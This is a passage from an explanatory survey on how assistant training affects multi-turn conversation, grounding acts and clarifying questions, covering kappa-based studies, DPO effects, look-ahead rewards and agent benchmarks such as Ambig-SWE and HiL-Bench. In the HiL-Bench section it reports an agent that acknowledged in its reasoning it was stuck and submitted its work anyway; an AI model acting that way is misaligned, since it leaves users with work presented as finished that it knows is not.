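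Researchers inserted reasoning flags at random into multi-turn prompts and checked whether the model wrote any reasoning when told to. An early version failed "abysmally" to switch reasoning on after the first turn.

More than half of this version's direct-answer training examples were conversations, averaging over six messages, but 93% of its reasoning examples contained just one exchange. The model learned to hold conversations and to reason, but did not combine the two. In other tests, too, changing the data for one mode had little effect on the other. So including dialogue somewhere in the training data is not always enough, and a model that learns a new habit only from opening messages may not carry it into later turns.

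The remedy was again to add the missing kind of data. Hugging Face's researchers took single-turn instructions from the Tulu 3 collection, had Qwen3-32B extend them to three user turns and write reasoning for each, and added the result to the training mixture. They report a dramatic improvement. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the announcement of the finished model, also lists multi-turn conversation among the areas where the model struggled in reasoning mode until the team generated data for it. However, the test with flags checks only whether the model reasons in later turns, not whether that reasoning takes earlier turns into account.

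Small models may need such help even with ordinary chat. When the same team fine-tuned an earlier SmolLM on a collection of science-heavy instructions, the model answered greetings like "How are you?" with equations. To correct this, the researchers wrote a set of everyday conversations, which they describe as crucial for giving small models basic chat abilities. LIMA, with 65 billion parameters, could manage some conversation with no dialogue examples, so the argument from pretraining probably holds better for large models than for small ones.

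## Checking that both sides understand the same thing

A model can follow a conversation well and still misunderstand what the user wants. People catch such errors with grounding acts, which researchers can count before and after each stage of assistant training.

### Three grounding acts

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, chose three acts that matter when an expert is helping someone:

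- A clarification request checks what the other party meant. A learner of English says that being leader of the class is "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?"
- An acknowledgement openly signals understanding, as "I see" does. The researchers counted only messages with no other purpose.
- A follow-up question asks for more about something the speaker has already understood. Someone's friends are upset that they are leaving for a new job, and a supporter asks whether they are happy about the job.

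Clarification requests and follow-up questions are easy to confuse. In *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, Benotti and Blackburn (2021) discuss a test, adapted from work by Gabsdil, that separates them by putting "OK" in front of the question. If someone says "There's only two people in the class", the reply "OK. Two people?" sounds odd, so "Two people?" is a clarification request. A lieutenant who hears of an accident can easily reply "OK. Who is hurt?", so that question is a follow-up.

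The simple test sometimes fails because "OK" can mean just "I heard you". An assistant with two Sams in the calendar could naturally write "OK. Which Sam?", even though this is a clarification request. Benotti and Blackburn therefore replace "OK" with a statement showing that the listener has understood and acted. "OK, I've moved the meeting. Which Sam?" makes no sense, but "OK, I've moved the meeting. Shall I book a room too?" is fine.

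### Frequency and placement

An assistant would be tiresome if it asked "Which Sam?" when the user knows only one Sam. Counting an assistant's questions doesn't show whether they were needed, so Shaikh and colleagues also measured whether a model used each act at the same points as a human expert.

Their measure is Cohen's kappa, written κ, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters. At each turn, the human either performs a given act or doesn't, and so does the model. Let $p_o$ be the share of turns on which they match, and $p_e$ the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each performs the act. Then

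$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose the human and the model each ask a follow-up question in 20 of 100 turns, and both ask in 10 of the same turns. They match on those 10 turns and on the 70 where neither asks, so $p_o$ is 0.80. By chance they would match on $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$ of turns, which gives a κ of 0.375. A model that asked in every turn would have a κ of 0.

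People don't agree perfectly about placement either. Two people who worked as therapists or counsellors independently wrote the next message at 50 points in emotional support conversations. Their agreement (κ) was 0.36 for follow-up questions, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarification requests, though the last figure is based on only four requests in total.

κ also depends partly on frequency. A model that rarely performs an act cannot get a high κ, even if it always picks a good moment, so a fall in κ can mean either that a model chooses worse moments or simply that it performs the act less often.

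### Replaying human conversations

For the main comparison, Shaikh and colleagues sampled 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At every turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and told it to play that role and write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both the real and the generated messages. When the researchers gave GPT-4 some labelled examples first, its labels matched their own well.

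This design gives the model and the human the same history. The model never has to deal with the consequences of its own replies, because the next history contains the human's message instead of the model's.

| Share of turns with each act (GPT-3.5 / human) | Emotional support | English lessons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 10.8% / 27.9% | 11.6% / 12.0% | 1.7% / 8.2% |
| Acknowledgement | 1.1% / 12.9% | 5.7% / 16.6% | 1.8% / 6.1% |
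| Clarification request | 0% / 3.1% | 0.6% / 3.8% | 0% / 0.3% |

The paper reports that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act than the humans'. The simple average of the nine reductions in the table is about 73%, so the gap is large either way, but it varies a lot. In English lessons, for example, GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers. The model agreed poorly with the humans on where to use grounding acts, with an average κ of about 0.11 for follow-up questions and acknowledgements and almost zero for clarification requests.

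Not all the missing grounding acts concern misunderstanding. The researchers read 160 cases in which the human had used a grounding act and the model had not. Among the cases they could classify, the model left out an empathetic acknowledgement in 44%, a follow-up question in 39%, and a clarification request in only 17%. Much of the "grounding gap" in these conversations therefore comes from the model showing less empathy and asking fewer follow-up questions than the human did. The missing clarification requests matter most when a request is ambiguous, as it is for a user with two Sams.

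GPT-3.5 is a finished assistant, so its results are only indirect evidence about training. One comparison between OpenAI's models does suggest that training matters. In the support conversations, a version of GPT-3.5 trained with an older procedure asked follow-up questions in 29% of turns, about as often as the humans, while GPT-4 did so in 12%. But outsiders can't see what changed between the procedures.

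### Before and after preference optimisation

Shaikh and colleagues turned to open models to study each stage of training separately. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example conversations and then applied DPO. They saved ten versions during each stage and replayed the emotional support conversations with every version.

The number of SFT steps had no detectable effect on κ, but the researchers followed the recipe of *Zephyr* (2023), whose fine-tuning examples are dialogues of several turns. The result therefore doesn't show whether single-turn fine-tuning does harm.

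For all three acts, κ tended to fall as the number of DPO steps increased. The correlation was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarification requests and −0.89 for acknowledgements, an average of −0.79. All ten versions came from one run, each building on the last, so they provide less evidence than ten separate runs would. The researchers started DPO from the fine-tuned version with the highest κ. Some of that version's lead was probably luck, so a small drop afterwards would not be surprising.

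They then ran the same test on the Archangel models, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) made to compare training methods in *KTO*. These included the original LLaMA 7B, the same model after SFT, and versions trained with SFT followed by either DPO or a simplified offline version of PPO. This version of PPO gives every preferred reply a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, instead of using a learned reward model.

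| Emotional support conversations | Follow-up questions | κ | Acknowledgements | κ | Clarification requests | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | – | 12.9% | – | 3.1% | – |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 20.0% | 0.18 | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.5% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT and DPO | 16.0% | 0.15 | 19.1% | 0.19 | 0.9% | 0.10 |
| LLaMA 7B, base model | 15.6% | 0.18 | 15.3% | 0.23 | 3.0% | 0.14 |
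| LLaMA 7B, SFT | 15.2% | 0.19 | 16.7% | 0.29 | 2.2% | 0.14 |
| LLaMA 7B, SFT and DPO | 11.2% | 0.12 | 16.1% | 0.18 | 2.1% | 0.05 |
| LLaMA 7B, SFT and PPO | 12.1% | 0.13 | 14.1% | 0.20 | 2.6% | 0.07 |

The base model already asked for clarification and gave acknowledgements about as often as people did. This supports the argument that models learn conversational habits in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning changed little, but agreement (κ) fell for every conversational act in both model families after preference optimisation.

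The results in the table are more mixed than the paper's summary that preference optimisation erodes grounding. In Mistral, acknowledgements and clarification requests became more frequent after DPO, but their κ fell. In LLaMA, all three acts became less frequent after DPO. After PPO, follow-up questions and acknowledgements became less frequent, while clarification requests became slightly more frequent.

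The published figures also allow a more direct check on placement. If the human performs an act in a share $h$ of turns, the model in a share $m$, and both in a share $x$, the definition of κ becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{2(x - hm)}{h + m - 2hm},$$

and solving for $x$ gives the share $x/m$ of the model's acts that coincide with the human's. For Mistral's follow-up questions, this share is 45% before DPO and 45% after it, where random placement would give 28%. So DPO made the model ask fewer follow-up questions, but those it still asked were just as well placed. In LLaMA, the share fell only from 50% to 46%.

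After DPO, acknowledgements were more poorly placed. In Mistral, the share that came at points where the human supporter had also acknowledged something fell from 37% to 27%. DPO added about 70 acknowledgements per 1,000 turns, but only about 6 of these came at such points. In LLaMA, the share fell from 34% to 27%.

The figures for Mistral's clarification requests are too uncertain to interpret. The replay covers about 1,100 supporter turns, so 0.5% and 0.9% are roughly five and ten requests, and both κ values have confidence intervals that include zero.

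### Whether missing dialogue is to blame

Shaikh and colleagues found that the preference data was a likely source of the decline in the Mistral runs. The data came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four replies to each of 64,000 prompts. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. DPO on such data pushes a model away from asking questions.

This count is crude because it includes every question in a reply, even one in a story. The rejected replies were also worse in other ways, and weaker models may write more stray questions. Still, the count is consistent with the fall in follow-up questions. It doesn't explain the misplaced acknowledgements, which mostly contain no questions.

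UltraFeedback is single-turn data with a single-turn reward, so the Mistral runs can't show whether the data or the reward caused the damage. The Archangel models help because two of their three sources of preference data contain real dialogue. One source is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), for which crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each step. *Leftover Lunch* (2023), which also trains on this collection, describes the examples as conversations in which only the final replies have preference labels.

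*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the second source, a set of branching conversations that volunteers wrote. Other volunteers ranked rival replies to the same message. People writing the user's side could ask for clarification, change their request or change the subject. The third source, Stanford Human Preferences, pairs Reddit posts with comments and contains no dialogue with an assistant.

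κ fell even though much of the preference data included earlier turns, so adding dialogue to the data is evidently not enough to prevent the decline. In all three sources, as in UltraFeedback, replies are judged one at a time, and a question gets no credit for the better answer it might lead to. Shaikh and colleagues also point to training on single steps as a cause.

That makes the single-turn reward the most likely cause, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Neither the Mistral nor the Archangel comparison includes a model trained on the same dialogues with a reward for the whole conversation. The Reddit data could also have caused a disproportionate share of the damage.

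Another possibility is that any preference training would lower κ. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) argues that training on preferences inherently moves a model away from ordinary human behaviour. Giving some human replies more weight than others shifts the model from what people usually write towards what raters like. Randomly reassigning the same weights to other replies shifts the model just as far from what people usually write. Since κ measures how closely a model matches people, it might fall somewhat even if raters had no preference about questions. The Archangel results can't separate this effect from that of raters disliking questions.

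### Telling the model to ask

If an assistant can still ask questions but doesn't, an instruction might get it to do so. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarification questions when needed, ask follow-up questions, and acknowledge what people said, but not to overdo any of these. In the support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 10.76% of turns to 42.32%, compared with 27.87% for humans. Acknowledgements rose from 1.05% to 2.54%, and clarification requests from none to 1.16%.

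The researchers regard this as overeager, with questions barely better placed than before, and conclude that prompting alone can't easily solve the problem. That seems too pessimistic for follow-up questions, where κ rose from 0.12 to 0.26, higher than for any other model they compared. By the same calculation as before, GPT-3.5 originally asked a follow-up question at 18% of the points where the human did, and at 64% with the instruction. The share of its follow-up questions that coincided with the human's fell only from 47% to 42%. Two human supporters with a κ of 0.36 who each asked in a third of turns would coincide in a little over half of their questions.

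The instruction did much less for clarification. The 1.16% amounts to about 13 requests, and a κ of −0.02 implies that the model made none of them where the human had made one. Shaikh and colleagues call this significantly worse than chance, but with so few requests from either the model or the humans, chance would usually produce no overlap either. The instruction can make the model ask for clarification occasionally, but there are too few cases to tell whether it does so at sensible moments.

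### Grounding in real conversations

Replays show what a model would write in someone else's conversation. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) instead studies people using assistants for their own purposes. It labels English conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and compares them with conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant and another the user.

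Their main result is that language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. However, these figures compare assistants with their users, who have a different role. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of turns, so on this measure the models did no worse than people in the same role.

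Models still differ in other ways when compared with human assistants. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. Repairs made up 18% of users' turns with models and 3% with human assistants. The tasks differed between the collections, which may explain part of these differences.

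The models acknowledged too much in these logs, whereas GPT-3.5 acknowledged far too little in the replays. The two studies define an acknowledgement slightly differently. In the replays, it had to be the whole message, while the later study also counts an opening such as "I can help you write a story". Such an opening can make it look as if the model has understood the user when it is only guessing.

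Grounding failures tended to recur in WildChat. Attempts to deal with one, such as repairs or rewordings of an earlier request, made up 12% of users' first messages. After one such message, the next had a 30% chance of being another. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but hard requests would also produce this pattern, since they are likely to go wrong repeatedly.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 opening prompts in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict from the prompt alone whether the user would go on to ask for more, seek clarification, repair something or do none of these. They kept only the prompts for which its prediction was confident and correct. A tested model should ask a follow-up question if the user would ask for more, request clarification if the user would seek clarification or repair something, and otherwise just answer.

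Seven models averaged 23% on this test. A model that never asked a question would score 24%, because about a quarter of the test prompts call for none. The seven models behaved almost the same way, answering directly in 96% of the cases where they should have and asking the right kind of question in only about 2% of the others. The reasoning model o3-mini also followed this pattern.

Some of the clarifying questions that Rifts expects are debatable. It requires one for "What causes tailbone pain?", which many doctors would begin to answer at once. A request to predict a football match may be hard because the model lacks current information, which asking the user wouldn't supply. The low scores therefore show that models rarely ask for clarification, but the scores exaggerate how often models should ask.

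Prompting helped again. When the predictor predicted trouble, the researchers added an instruction to ask a question, and the score of Llama 3.1 8B rose to 54%. The model could ask when instructed to, and the predictor determined when it should. This test favours the predictor, though, because the researchers chose the prompts using predictors of the same kind.

The newest models in the Rifts comparison were o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the assistants of late 2026, so its scores should not be taken to describe current systems. *Is That Clear?* (November 2026) still cites the earlier finding that models produce far fewer grounding acts than humans. It also raises a possible drawback of closing the gap. Users who answer an assistant's clarifying questions may feel better understood and may then check its answer less carefully, even when the answer is wrong.

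## Asking before answering

An assistant that asks a clarifying question, such as "Which Sam?", initiates repair on the user's request before acting on it. Models seldom do this unprompted. One likely reason is that they are trained with a reward that scores one reply at a time.

Several other cautious replies don't replace a clarifying question. An assistant that refuses doesn't ask for the detail it needs to continue. One that hedges, for example by saying "I've assumed you mean Sam Okafor", picks a reading and leaves the user to object. An assistant can also answer every reading, but Lachenmaier and colleagues note that this can be inefficient in conversation. It also fails when the request is for an action, since moving both Sams' meetings is wrong whichever Sam the user meant.

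An assistant may also ask a question out of habit, when it doesn't need the answer. *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from long tasks to test how agents handle the gaps, counts a question as unnecessary if the task already contains the answer, and as redundant if the agent has already asked something similar.

### What a question is worth

In an example with invented numbers, a request has two readings. The user means one 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time. A reply earns 1 if it does what the user wanted and 0 otherwise.

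If the reward is based on a single reply, guessing the more likely reading earns 0.6 on average. Asking a question earns about 0 because it leaves the task unfinished, so training on this reward pushes the model towards guessing.

Now score two exchanges. After a question, the user answers and the model succeeds 95% of the time. Subtracting 0.1 for the user's trouble gives 0.85, well above 0.6. But guessing also gets a second exchange, in which the user can correct a wrong guess. Suppose that the model acts properly on a correction 90% of the time, and that correcting it costs the user 0.2, twice as much as answering a question. Guessing then earns

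$$0.6 + 0.4 \times (0.9 - 0.2) = 0.88,$$

which is slightly better than asking.

| | Scored on one reply | Scored over two exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | about 0 | 0.85 |
| Guess; model takes 90% of corrections | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| Guess; model takes 50% of corrections | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Guess; nobody can undo the action | 0.6 | 0.6 |

So the value of asking depends on how well correction works. With these numbers, guessing is the better policy only if the model takes more than 82.5% of corrections. An assistant that moves a calendar entry can afford to guess if it is good at accepting "No, I meant Sam Reyes". An assistant that is about to email one Sam's salary details to the other cannot, because no correction will unsend the message. (The table is generous to guessing here, since it gives a harmful mistake the same score as doing nothing.)

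More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the likelier reading is right, $c$ the chance that the model takes a correction, and $k$ the penalty for having to make one. The expected value of guessing is then $p + (1-p)(c-k)$. If the model takes 90% of corrections, this exceeds 0.85 when $p$ is above 50%. If it takes half of them, $p$ must be above 79%. If the action can't be undone, $p$ must be above 85%.

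The formula assumes that the user notices every wrong guess. If users notice only half of them, the value of guessing falls from 0.88 to 0.74 for a model that takes 90% of corrections, and asking is better again. A guess is therefore worth more if the reply makes clear which Sam the model picked.

A single-turn reward can favour a clarifying question, since a careful rater may prefer it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which automatic single-turn rewards did not. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also makes two unrequested changes, converting everything to lower case and dropping common words. The other asks which options the user wants. The code scored higher when a model rated helpfulness. A check of the solution gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code.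 The question scored much higher only under rewards that took later turns into account.

### Training that looks ahead

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, built such a reward for short factual questions. Many of these have several acceptable answers, for example because "football" means different sports to different people. The researchers treated each acceptable answer as the one that a different user wanted, and then proceeded in four steps:

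1. A model that they had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions wrote six candidates for each prompt.
2. A simulated user, who knew which answer they wanted, replied to each candidate.
3. A separate model read the prompt, the clarifying question and the reply, and gave a final answer.
4. The candidate that got the most users their answer became the preferred example for DPO.

For comparison, they ranked the same candidates with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the users' answers that a system found with the share of its own answers that were right.

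| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with single-turn reward | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with two-exchange reward | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The reward based on later turns added about five points for every model. The single-turn reward helped Llama 2 and made little difference to the others. These results partly fill a gap in the Archangel comparison, which had no model with a reward for later turns. The base model and candidate replies stay the same and only the reward changes, so the results are direct evidence that single-turn rewards are a poor way to identify good clarifying questions.

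Every system in the last three rows always asks, so these results don't directly show that such rewards stop a model from asking. Zhang and colleagues trained another version to choose between asking and answering, with ties going to the direct answer. The Llama 2 model responded with a question of its own to about 12% of the questions after fine-tuning and 56% after DPO with the two-exchange reward, and its F1 rose from 21.3 to 24.3. Zhang and colleagues did not train a version with a single-turn reward for comparison.

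This version also learned to ask more often without learning much about ambiguity. Its choices of when to ask matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. It was better at recognising when a direct answer would do, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 55.4% for random choice.

Clarification also raised Llama 2's score on questions that people had marked as unambiguous, from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general. But their simulated user knew the answer, and although they threw out replies that contained it, a reply could still give a strong hint. A reward based on the outcome would teach a model to seek such hints, which real users who ask a factual question don't have.

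Wu and colleagues extended the idea to longer tasks. For a reply $y_t$ after the history $h_t$, their reward is the expected score of the whole conversation, given the user's goal $g$:

$$\mathrm{MR}(y_t \mid h_t, g) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_T, y_T \mid g)\big].$$

The expectation is an average over the ways the conversation could continue. It was estimated from three sampled continuations of up to two more exchanges each, in which GPT-4o-mini played a user with a hidden goal and a habit of giving vague instructions. The score $R$ is task success plus a judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was, minus a length penalty.

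They trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way on editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. One comparison was the same model prompted to ask clarifying and follow-up questions. Online DPO training raised success at mathematics from 11.0% to 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and success at coding from 9.3% to 13.0%, compared with 11.0%. These scores are still low. The judge's rating of interactivity in document editing doubled from 46 to 92, but this is less impressive because the training reward included a similar rating.

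The test with people is more convincing. Among 201 participants who wrote short documents, those using the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those using the original and 15.6% less than those using the prompted version. So an assistant can ask questions and still save its user time. The prompted version evidently asked worse questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

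Training a model to ask clarifying questions also makes it ask more often when a request is clear. Wu and colleagues tested the model they had trained only on coding with questions about a passage, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The difference between those rates grew from 7 points to 25, so the model had become better at telling the two apart. Whether a user would notice depends on how common ambiguous requests are. If one request in ten were ambiguous, the trained model would ask about 5 needed and 25 needless questions per 100 requests, while the original would ask about 2 and 9. With either model, the user would get roughly five needless questions for every useful one.

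### Simulated conversations from single prompts

Both methods start from single prompts and invent what follows, which makes it hard to say whether they count as dialogue training.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to ask questions using only opening prompts and the model's own first replies. They used simulated later turns to decide which reply the model should prefer, but left those turns out of its training text. The data is single-turn even though the reward covers more than one turn, so a model can learn to ask better questions without any dialogue in its assistant training.

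It can't learn to use the answers that way. The separate model in step three used them, and the researchers trained that model on short dialogues. When they merged the two models, F1 fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points, but for all three base models it stayed higher than with a single-turn reward.

CollabLLM is dialogue training by any ordinary definition. For its offline variants, the researchers generated 500 conversations for each of the three tasks, averaging about five exchanges, and trained the model on its later replies as well as its first. No person took part in those conversations, so a developer who has only isolated problems can use this method to turn them into dialogue.

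The reward seems to matter at least as much as the format of the data in teaching a model to ask clarifying questions. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence comes from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and mostly from factual questions with short answers.

### Knowing which question to ask

An assistant that has decided to ask must still find the right question. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) distinguish two problems that call for a question. A request is ambiguous if it has several readings, each of which the assistant could carry out, as with the two Sams. It is underspecified if essential information is missing even under a single reading. "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" has one clear meaning but can't be answered as stated. A model can guess which reading of an ambiguous request is meant, but here it would have to make up the number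 of eggs Janet started with.

QuestBench tests models on underspecified problems because it is possible to prove which questions are right. Each problem consists of variables, rules that connect them, some known values and a target. The researchers remove enough information that the model needs one more value to work out the target. The model sees a list of possible questions and must choose one that asks for such a value. In the egg problem, it should ask how many eggs Janet started with. Asking how many she ate would be useless, because that is already known.

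In tests between June 2024 and March 2025, the best models chose correctly in over 90% of school mathematics problems. No model reached 50% on logic puzzles or block-stacking planning problems, where the lists averaged 38 and 46 options respectively. A simple search program with enough depth solved over 90% of each.

A model that could solve a complete problem could still fail to identify what was missing from an incomplete one. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one version of each of the 1,150 logic puzzles when the missing information was filled in, but it chose the right question for only 37% of the puzzles. Some of those solutions were probably lucky, since the answer was either true or false and one success was enough for a puzzle to count. In planning, models chose the right question more often on problems they could solve, but Gemini still reached only 54%.

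These models are now old, and current ones would very likely do better. The separation between solving and asking probably matters more than the scores. Reinforcement learning on fully stated problems gives a model practice at solving them but not at noticing missing information. QuestBench also supplies the questions to choose from, so a model that passes it may still never ask one unprompted.

### Agents that act before asking

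The same mistake does more harm when the model is an agent, which takes many steps on its own with tools such as a code editor. An agent can spend hours building on a wrong guess it made in the first minute.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions of 500 real software problems from GitHub, leaving out details. Agents could question a simulated user who had the full description, but they almost never did so without instructions to. The researchers then mixed full and shortened descriptions and varied the instructions, from saying that the agent could ask if anything was unclear to saying that asking was critical to success.

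| Model | Neutral: failed to ask | Neutral: asked needlessly | Strong: failed to ask | Strong: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Failures to ask are measured as a share of the shortened descriptions, and needless questions as a share of the full ones. Strong encouragement to ask reduced both kinds of error in Claude Sonnet 4. It made Llama ask questions in nearly every case, whether or not they were needed, and for unclear reasons it made DeepSeek stop asking. A prompt can evidently change how often a model asks without making it better at asking only when necessary.

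Qwen 3 Coder could ask useful questions, but it never asked any under these instructions, even with strong encouragement. When the researchers made questions compulsory, it asked the user about six per problem, drew out more information than any other model, and solved significantly more problems than it did without asking. On shortened descriptions, compulsory questions raised success rates by up to 74% compared with not asking. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it had with full descriptions. It asked only about four questions per problem because it explored the code first and then asked for what it couldn't find there.

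Some gaps show up only once the work has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five such gaps. One question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races, but nothing in the database defines "quick". An agent can ask a simulated colleague, who replies only to questions that target a real gap. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had to ask from the task description alone, and 61% when it could explore the database.

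Even so, models did much worse when they had to ask for missing details. Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the details and 39% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10%. The scoring exaggerates the weakness somewhat, because an agent has to obtain every missing detail to pass a task. An agent with an independent 80% chance of obtaining each of four details would obtain all four only 41% of the time.

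Trinh and colleagues also examined how the agents failed. The GPT models mostly worked confidently from wrong beliefs and seldom noticed that anything was missing. Opus often did notice, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Better detection of ambiguity would not be enough for such a model.

They then trained Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.3 for every question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for every irrelevant or repeated one, and a further reward at the end for the share of gaps found. The model found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. Training on databases also helped with programming, and vice versa. Most of this reward can be calculated as soon as the model asks a question, because annotators had recorded in advance what was missing. A reward on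 single replies can therefore teach a model to ask questions if somebody has written down which ones are worth asking, but ordinary preference data contains no such record.

Current models do much better when their instructions require clarification. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, turned 100 jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, into tasks in which an agent questions a simulated client and then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed all the tests on 67% of the jobs, and scored 87.5% on separate questions about what the client wanted. The researchers ran two weaker models with and without the client:

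| Share of jobs passed | No questions | With questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions thus recovered between half and two-thirds of the performance lost to the missing requirements. Scores without questions are very low partly because of the design. The information the client discloses includes how the tests will start the program and what output they require, which no agent could reliably guess.

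Models still seldom ask questions when their instructions don't insist on it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits, some of whom leave requirements out. In tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model in more than 5%. In tasks that involve taking an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user had wanted to review things first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% when the user had told them to go ahead. So agents respond to what users say about being consulted, but they are much worse at working out for themselves that something is missing. *iPrefBench* (2026) found the same with agents that operate a phone, which phrased nearly all their questions well but often failed to recognise when one was necessary.

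### When questions become a burden

Having agents ask about everything would be a poor remedy, partly because most of the questions they already ask don't address missing information. Of 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the 53% may have been sensible checks before an action, but users dislike repeating what they have just explained.

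Asking more questions doesn't guarantee better results either. In *PersonaCUABench*, four models did better on runs of a task in which they asked a question than on runs in which they didn't, and five did worse. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions and completed 3% of them, while a Claude model that asked far less often completed 11%. This comparison is weak because the two models differ in much more than how often they ask. The *PersonaCUABench* result is better evidence because it compares the same model on the same task, although the simulated user sometimes gave answers that contradicted the task.

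People seem to manage this better. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite work in which human speakers weigh the effort before asking and usually give up on a repair after one or two turns, while models asked more clarification questions than people did and asked more of them as the conversation went on. Differences in instructions and task most likely explain why this result seems inconsistent with the finding that models hardly ever ask. Llama 3.1 70B could be made to ask in almost every case, and a model that can't judge well when to ask will ask too rarely or too often, depending on the prompt.

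Researchers have started to design for this. *CONTRA* (2026) keeps only questions whose answers would change how a program behaves. With four coding agents, it balanced missed and needless questions better than the methods it was compared with. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget of questions, and treats the burden on the user as depending on how readable and well justified the questions are, as well as how many there are.

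Good questions have a subtler drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions, such as installation within a week.

People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time reading the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because their recommendations fit their preferences better. But people were most likely to miss mistakes in the part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, someone who had said whether they wanted to install the lock themselves was less likely to object that installation would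 come too late.

This complicates the worked example, which treated asking and correcting as alternatives. If answering a question makes users less watchful, they are less likely to catch the remaining errors. For example, a user who has answered "Which Sam?" may not notice that the assistant booked the right Sam but wrongly chose nine o'clock.

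## Changing an answer after being told it is wrong

A user who does notice the nine o'clock booking may write only "That's wrong, try again." As with "Huh?", the assistant must work out what the problem is, but here the user also claims that there is an error.

Revision means producing a new answer after being told, truthfully and without a hint, that the last one was wrong. To test it, researchers have a program check each answer and reply with something like "Incorrect, please try again" only when the answer is wrong. The model therefore has to produce a better answer but doesn't have to judge whether the feedback is true.

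Being told only that an answer is wrong is more informative when there are fewer alternatives. If the assistant moved one Sam's meeting and the calendar has two Sams, "wrong Sam" identifies the right one. If the answer to a mathematics problem can be any whole number from 0 to 999, "wrong" rules out just one of 1,000 possible answers.

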